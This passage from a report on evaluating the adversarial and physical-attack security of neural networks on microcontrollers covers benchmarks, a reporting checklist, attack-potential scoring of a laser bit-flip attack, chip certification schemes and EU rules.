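They timed initialization, memory transfers, inference and post-processing separately, and the results depended heavily on which stages were counted. On one configuration of the MAX78000, a small network took 2.96 milliseconds to run, but loading the network and its data took 44.89 milliseconds. On their largest network, the MILK-V board completed 0.01 inferences per millijoule with initialization included and 2.75 without it. The board therefore ranks at the bottom for energy efficiency if a sensor starts the accelerator for every reading, but at the top if the accelerator stays on.

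Fixing the clock speed helps compare chip designs, but a product may run several times faster and give an attacker proportionally more queries per hour. The power measurements don't help assess leakage either, because Millar and colleagues took only 50 samples a second, which is enough for average power but far too slow to record what happens during an inference. Their pipeline gives each chip the same network structure, but because they left model accuracy out of the study, it doesn't show that the chips make the same decisions.

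| Condition | MLPerf Tiny, closed division | RobustBench | Millar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same float model; integer version may differ | Float model of each entry | Same structure in 8 bits; separate file for each chip |
| Firmware | Submitter's own, with published code | None | Separate code for each chip |
| Test data | Fixed | Fixed | No accuracy test |
| Attack | None | AutoAttack | None |
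| Attack budget | None | Fixed size of change | None |
| Board | Any, named in the results | None | Named boards, mostly at 100 MHz |
| Measurement points | Fixed for speed, accuracy and energy | Input and output of the float model | Four stages timed separately |

Almakhdhub's *Security Evaluation of MCUS Defenses* describes BenchIoT, a 2019 benchmark suite that compares defences for ordinary microcontroller software on 14 measures of security, speed, memory and energy. BenchIoT covers attacks that take control of a running program, but not attacks on a neural network. No security benchmark for embedded models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though a small one would be easy to miss.

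### A reporting checklist

Until such a benchmark exists, readers depend on what researchers report. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for testing defences. The checklist includes stating a precise threat model, attacking the defence adaptively, releasing code and models, and showing how the results change with the size of the attack. The list below extends this advice to devices.

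1. Deployed model and firmware: give the hash of each, the versions of the converter and runtime, and the exact board. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later result is for the same model.
2. Clean accuracy and parity rate: report how often the device disagrees with any simulated version used in the test, on attacked as well as ordinary inputs. Without this rate, readers can't tell how far a result from the simulation applies to the device.
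3. Access level: state what the attacker receives from the device and what they already know about it. Terms such as "black-box" are too vague.
4. Data: list the images used for each step. A surrogate trained on the target's own training images may overstate what an outsider could do.
5. Attack code: give the library version, settings, seed and number of starts, along with the settings that the researchers tried and rejected. Two programs with the same name can run very different attacks.
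6. Budgets: give separate limits for the size of the change, one-time queries, queries per input and time with the device. For physical attacks, add the faults, traces and equipment. A single total can hide the limit that would stop a real attacker.
7. Robust accuracy over a range of budgets: a curve allows readers to compare two studies at a limit that both cover, even if their main results use different ones. A second curve over the number of queries shows whether a lockout would help. If 5,000 queries do almost as much damage as 50,000, a lockout has to stop the attacker much sooner.
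8. Uncertainty: give the number of test inputs, a confidence interval and the spread over repeated runs. For a surrogate attack, repeat the training of the surrogate too, because one copy may turn out better by chance.
9. Failed attempts: state which attempts the success rate counts, and report crashes, rejected inputs and unchanged images separately. These can all disappear into an average.
10. Adaptive attack: for a defence, describe the attack designed to beat it and how the researchers checked that this attack works. A defence that stops only older attacks may offer little protection.
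11. On-device cost: for a defence, give the extra memory, time and energy measured on the board. For an attack, give the time it occupies the device.
12. Released material: link to the model, code, attacked inputs and each input's result. If the researchers withhold something, they should say what and why.

### The checklist for one published study

The next table applies the list to Huckelberry and colleagues' main result, that the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model kept 38.0% accuracy under their PGD attack.

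| Item | Stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model and firmware | Network type, 8-bit format and three boards | Hashes; converter, runtime and compiler; which board produced the 38.0% |
| Clean accuracy and parity | Clean accuracy | Parity rate |
| Access level | Final decision only; attacker knows the model is 8-bit and has similar images | Nothing important |
| Data | 50,000 training images for queries, 1,000 test images for the attack | Which 1,000 images |
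| Attack code | Library for the extraction step; 10 rounds of training | Library version; PGD's steps, step size and starts; seed; which surrogate produced the 38.0% |
| Budgets | Change of 8/255, 50,000 one-time queries, hours on each board | Computing time for the surrogate |
| Range of budgets | Line charts of accuracy under attack | Effect of using fewer queries |
| Uncertainty | Number of test images | Confidence intervals; results for repeated surrogates |
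| Failed attempts | Accuracy over all test images, which includes failures | Results for each image |
| Adaptive attack | Not applicable, because the study tests no defence | |
| On-device cost | Query time, averaged over 1,000 queries | Nothing important |
| Released material | None | Links to the model, code and attacked images |

The study reports access and time with the device well, though many papers leave these out. Its description is detailed enough for another laboratory to build a similar attack, but not to check the 38.0% figure. The missing PGD settings matter most, because an attack with ten steps and one with a hundred can transfer very differently. The study also doesn't explain how the output pins it reads represent ten classes, which would take at least four pins if each is either on or off.

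Costa and Pinto made their study easier to check by publishing their code, listing the attack settings in an appendix, and having two researchers run the experiments on separate boards of the same type. Huckelberry and colleagues could therefore reuse their Square Attack settings. Some distances in Costa and Pinto's results still exceed the limits they state, but the open code gives others a way to find the cause.

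### Tuning to the benchmark

One objection to a fixed benchmark is that makers will tune their products to it. MLPerf Tiny's image classifier has to get 170 of 200 images right. In Rane's tests, using a different set of calibration images changed about seven decisions in 200. A maker who had a model that got 168 right, and who was free to choose the calibration images, could keep converting the model with different sets until two near-ties came out right. MLPerf Tiny's closed division makes this harder by supplying the calibration set.

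EEMBC, an industry consortium that runs an energy benchmark for small devices, publishes a reason for each of its rules, and several are meant to prevent cheating. It requires a typical chip so that nobody can submit an unusually efficient one, and a temperature of at least 21 °C because chips leak less current when cold. All power must come from the energy monitor, so a device cannot draw on a hidden capacitor. EEMBC also requires the same firmware for the energy, speed and accuracy tests. A security benchmark needs that rule even more, since a maker could otherwise switch on a slow defence for the attack test and switch it off for the speed test.

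These rules don't stop a maker from training a defence to beat one particular attack. Organizers can keep some test images secret and replace them each round, but outside laboratories then can't repeat the test until the organizers release the old set. Organizers can also let anyone submit a stronger attack and lower a product's score when it succeeds, as RobustBench does, so a maker gains nothing by tuning a defence against a weak attack.

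Researchers can unintentionally tune a defence to a particular attack. Costa and Pinto tried several settings for each defence and kept the one that did best against PGD. They then tested it with six other attacks, which is good practice. But one of these, AutoAttack, includes two improved versions of PGD, so their C&W results are a more independent check.

Tuning a product until a strong, varied set of attacks fails makes its users safer. The risk is treating the score as proof that other attacks will fail too.

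### Publishing attack code

The other objection is that published attack code helps criminals. This objection is stronger for embedded devices than for cloud services, because one attack can work on every unit of a product that the maker can't update.

Publishing the code for an attack would hardly help attackers, who already have FGSM, PGD and the Square Attack in free software libraries. Defenders need the code to find out whether a reported attack failed because the model was robust or because the attack was faulty. Other researchers can also find flawed tests, such as those of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, much more easily if they can run the code.

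The case for releasing attack material is weaker when it works against a product in use. Code that attacks a public MLPerf Tiny model gives an attacker a method, but the attacker still has to extract or imitate the product's model. A printable pattern that hides people from a particular doorbell, or the exact laser position and timing for a particular lock, removes that work. Researchers should tell the maker before releasing such material and agree on a publication date. If the maker can't repair the product, researchers can publish the method and a demonstration on a public model, and withhold the working pattern or fault settings.

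Researchers can still let others check a withheld result. They can have an independent laboratory repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement, much as certification laboratories do for confidential products. They can also publish a hash of the withheld files, so that anyone who later receives the files can confirm they haven't changed. The hash doesn't show that the attack works, so the report should say who has repeated it and on how many devices.

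## Certification and the rating of an attacker's effort

Makers of payment cards and other security chips pay independent laboratories to attack their products. The laboratories score how much effort the easiest successful attack takes, rather than reporting robust accuracy or a success rate, and the product passes if the score is high enough. This score, called the attack potential, comes from Common Criteria, an international set of rules for evaluating product security.

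### The factors and their points

The maker first writes a Security Target, which states what the product protects, which threats it should resist and in which configuration. The laboratory then looks for attacks that disprove those claims. Common Criteria's general evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), rates each attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment it requires.

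Smart-card laboratories use a more detailed table from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The table replaces the window of opportunity with the number of samples needed, on the assumption that an attacker can buy the product and work on it without a time limit. This assumption also holds for a shop-bought doorbell. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025) keeps the window of opportunity as a factor for larger equipment in protective casings.

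Each factor gets points twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another unit. Finding covers everything up to the first successful demonstration. Repeating assumes a different attacker who has full instructions, including where to aim a laser and when to fire. The attack potential is the total of both sets of points.

| Factor | Points for finding / repeating |
|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0; a day 1/3; a week 2/4; a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
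| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical (strict need-to-know) 6/5; critical+ (a few individuals) 9, not practical to repeat |
| Samples | Under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialized 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke tools 7/8 |
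| Open samples | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

An expert can devise new attacks, while a proficient attacker can follow a detailed procedure. Restricted knowledge is available under a non-disclosure agreement, and sensitive knowledge is available only to particular teams at the manufacturer. Equipment counts as standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. An open sample is a unit on which the evaluator can run test software or switch off protections.

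The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the product's rating. If that attack scores below 16 points, the product gets no rating. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. An attack also counts as High if it isn't practical, for example because it uses up too many samples of the product. For a product made in 20,000 copies, the limit is 1,025 samples for finding the attack and 248 for repeating it.

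Repeating the attack adds no points to the rating if the first attack reveals a master key that all units share. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, because once someone has extracted the weights from one doorbell, nobody has to extract them again from other doorbells that use them.

### Scoring the laser attack

Dumont and colleagues used a laser to force five weight bits to 1, which cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 92% to 39%. Their attack is a good test of the table, but they give neither the working time nor the number of chips, so both have to be estimated. Suppose the attacker targets a product with the same microcontroller, and its maker offers the firmware for download.

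| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mapping the memory, choosing the bits, timing the laser: up to a month (estimate) | 3 | Opening the chip and aligning the laser: up to a day (estimate) | 3 |
| Expertise | Adapting a published attack to a new chip: expert | 5 | Following instructions on a ready-made bench: proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Weights are in the downloadable firmware: public | 0 | Included in the instructions | 0 |
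| Samples | Fewer than 10 chips (estimate) | 0 | Fewer than 10 chips (estimate) | 0 |
| Equipment | Laser bench: specialized | 3 | The same bench | 4 |
| Open samples | Anyone can buy the chip and load test code: public | 0 | Not allowed | – |
| Total | | 11 | | 9 |

The total is 20, the highest score in the Basic band. Dumont and colleagues milled away the chip's packaging, but ENISA gives no points for removing a simple package. Unlike their test firmware, the product's firmware wouldn't signal when to fire, so the month for finding the attack has to include working out the timing.

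Changing a single judgement is often enough to change the rating.

| Changed judgement | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Basic |
| Finding the attack uses up 10 to 29 chips | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Repeating takes up to a week | 21 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Finding takes more than a month | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Only particular teams at the maker have the weights | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
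| The laser counts as bespoke | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Both of the last two | 28 | Moderate |
| The method becomes routine, so a proficient attacker can find the attack in a week | 16 | Basic |

If the maker strictly controlled the chips that can run test code, the open-sample factor could add another 5 points. The evaluator would then also have to score the attack without such chips and normally take the lower total.

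ENISA and PSA Certified, a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, rate laser equipment differently. ENISA lists a high-end laser workstation as specialized, which fits the price of about €100,000 that Gaine and colleagues estimated. PSA Certified (2022) uses almost the same points but treats laser equipment as bespoke. Its 2022 rules for the Level 3 certificate cover attacks of up to 20 points, so the attack falls within that level under ENISA's equipment rating and outside it under PSA Certified's.

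The score also doesn't reflect some differences that matter to a device maker. An electromagnetic set-up gets the same equipment points as a laser that costs more than three times as much. Reliability affects the score mainly through attack time, which PSA Certified defines as the time an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success. A fault that works in 13% of attempts reaches a 50% chance after five attempts, so if each attempt takes a few seconds, it scores the same as a fault that works every time.

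The total also does not measure damage. An attack on a smart card either reveals the key or fails, but an attack on a model can reduce its accuracy by any amount. The Security Target therefore has to define success before anyone can score an attack on a model, for example as a stranger opening a lock within ten attempts.

### What the certification schemes test

#### Common Criteria and the EU's version of it

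A Common Criteria certificate covers what the Security Target claims, as does a certificate under the EU's scheme, EUCC. A model's robustness is therefore within scope only if the maker includes it in the Security Target.

Few makers have a reason to do so. Suppose an expert spends a week and uses standard equipment to design a printed pattern that hides people from a doorbell camera. Finding the attack scores 8 points. Repeating it adds 0 points, because a layman can do it in a few minutes with a sheet of paper. The total of 8 is below the 16 needed for any rating, so one such pattern would make the product fail.

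The result also depends on where the product is installed, because Common Criteria lets the evaluator exclude attacks that the product's surroundings prevent. For example, a locked cabinet might rule out tampering with a pump sensor, but a doorbell on a street lacks that protection.

#### SESIP and PSA Certified

SESIP is a method for evaluating the platforms on which makers build connected devices. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 17927:2023* (2023), it builds on Common Criteria and makes component evaluations easier to reuse. A device maker can then rely on the chip maker's certificate instead of paying for the same tests again.

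PSA Certified applies this method to a chip's root of trust. This is the small set of hardware and software that the rest of the device relies on for security, including secure boot, key storage and the check on firmware updates. Arm started the scheme and gave it to the industry association GlobalPlatform in September 2025, according to GlobalPlatform's *About PSA Certified*. Levels 2 and 3 follow SESIP, according to Business Wire.

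Under the 2022 rules, a chip at Level 2 has to resist every attack of up to 15 points, and a chip at Level 3 every attack of up to 20. Level 2 excludes physical attacks that must be repeated on each unit, and includes a physical attack only if the attack reveals a secret shared by all units that then makes an easy attack possible. PSA Certified scores one example, a glitch that exposes a shared key, at 13 points.

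The neural network usually runs as ordinary application code, outside the root of trust. Evaluators assume that an attacker already controls that part of the device, so taking it over adds no points to the rating of the attacker's effort. A doorbell can therefore contain a chip certified at Level 3 and still fail to detect a person wearing a shirt with a pattern designed to fool the network.

The certificate protects the model indirectly. In one test, the laboratory changes a bit in the firmware or its signature and checks that the device refuses to start the altered firmware. This refusal would stop an attacker from permanently replacing the weights. A locked debug port also makes the weights harder to read out. Neither measure stops the laser attack, which happens long after the start-up check.

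### What the law and the standards ask

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, manipulated pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or attack budget. It leaves the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

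These duties were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A doorbell that only detects whether someone is there will probably not count as high-risk.

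The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more devices, because it applies to most products with software that can connect to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, they will also have to assess the risks, sell only products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act doesn't mention adversarial examples, so it is unclear when a model's weakness to a printed pattern would count as a vulnerability.

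A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. The maker still has to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

Four sets of standards bear on how to test:

- **ETSI EN 304 223**, published around the turn of 2026, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Developers have to test a system's security before release, and operators before they put it into use. It recommends independent testers and asks developers to check whether outputs allow users to reconstruct private parts of the model. A major update calls for a new round of tests.
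- **ISO/IEC 24029** deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. A proof for the float model doesn't automatically hold for the 8-bit one.
- **ISO/IEC 27090**, still a draft in 2025, is guidance on threats such as poisoning, evasion and model theft. Guidance helps a tester choose attacks but gives no pass mark.
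- **prEN 18282**, in preparation at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is to specify cybersecurity measures for the AI Act. Once the Commission formally recognizes it, makers who follow it can presume that they meet the requirements it covers.

None of these sets the number of queries, traces or faults that an embedded model has to withstand, so a manufacturer can meet a duty to test by using a weak attack.

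### The case for adapting chip certification

Chip laboratories already have much of what the certification of embedded AI lacks, including lasers and probes, confidentiality agreements, and years of practice in agreeing on how much effort an attack takes. CEA-Leti's *Evaluating the robustness of embedded neural network models* (2024) argues that certifying AI systems first requires reliable ways to evaluate them, and offers its bit-forcing experiments on microcontrollers as groundwork.

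The PICTURE project brought CEA-Leti and the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne together with the chip maker STMicroelectronics and the identity company IDEMIA for 42 months from February 2021. The main use was face recognition, and the partners also set out to test whether protections developed for cryptographic chips work for neural networks. They hoped that their recommendations would become a basis for future standards and certification. Dumont later moved to SGS Brightsight, one of the laboratories behind PSA Certified's rules for rating attacks.

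The approach is most convincing for faults and leakage, because chip laboratories already test for both. Such tests are also clearly needed. Dumont and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no defence against bit-flip attacks that anyone had tested with physical faults.

Attack potential is a much less convincing measure for attacks on the input than for physical attacks. A pass-or-fail rule makes sense when a good product can block every low-effort attack, but no known training method achieves this for a neural network. A scheme could instead require a minimum robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks and use attack potential only for physical access. This would be a new kind of certificate, closer to a benchmark run by an independent laboratory.

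### Why a certificate isn't enough

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University. In her team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smart cards, became public after the certification date. This figure is a share of vulnerabilities, not of products, and some of the flaws may have been impossible to find earlier. Buyers still have to check for vulnerabilities disclosed since certification.

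Retraining models makes this problem worse. New weights can be much easier to break than the old ones, as Hector and colleagues' repeated training runs showed. According to ENISA, testing a new chip at the highest level takes about three person-months, so a maker who retrains every month could never keep such a certificate up to date. Freezing the model to keep the certificate would leave known weaknesses in place.

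An attack's rating also falls once the certification bodies consider its method established, because ENISA then stops counting the time and expertise that went into inventing the method. In the laser example, the rating drops from 20 points to 16 for the same chip and the same weights.

Smart-card schemes have a partial answer called composite evaluation, in which one laboratory certifies the chip and another tests only the software added to it. The second laboratory's work takes one to three person-months at the highest level. A model could be treated as added software. The maker would keep the chip's certificate, run automated attacks on every new set of weights, and return to the laboratory when the runtime, the architecture or the best known attack changes.
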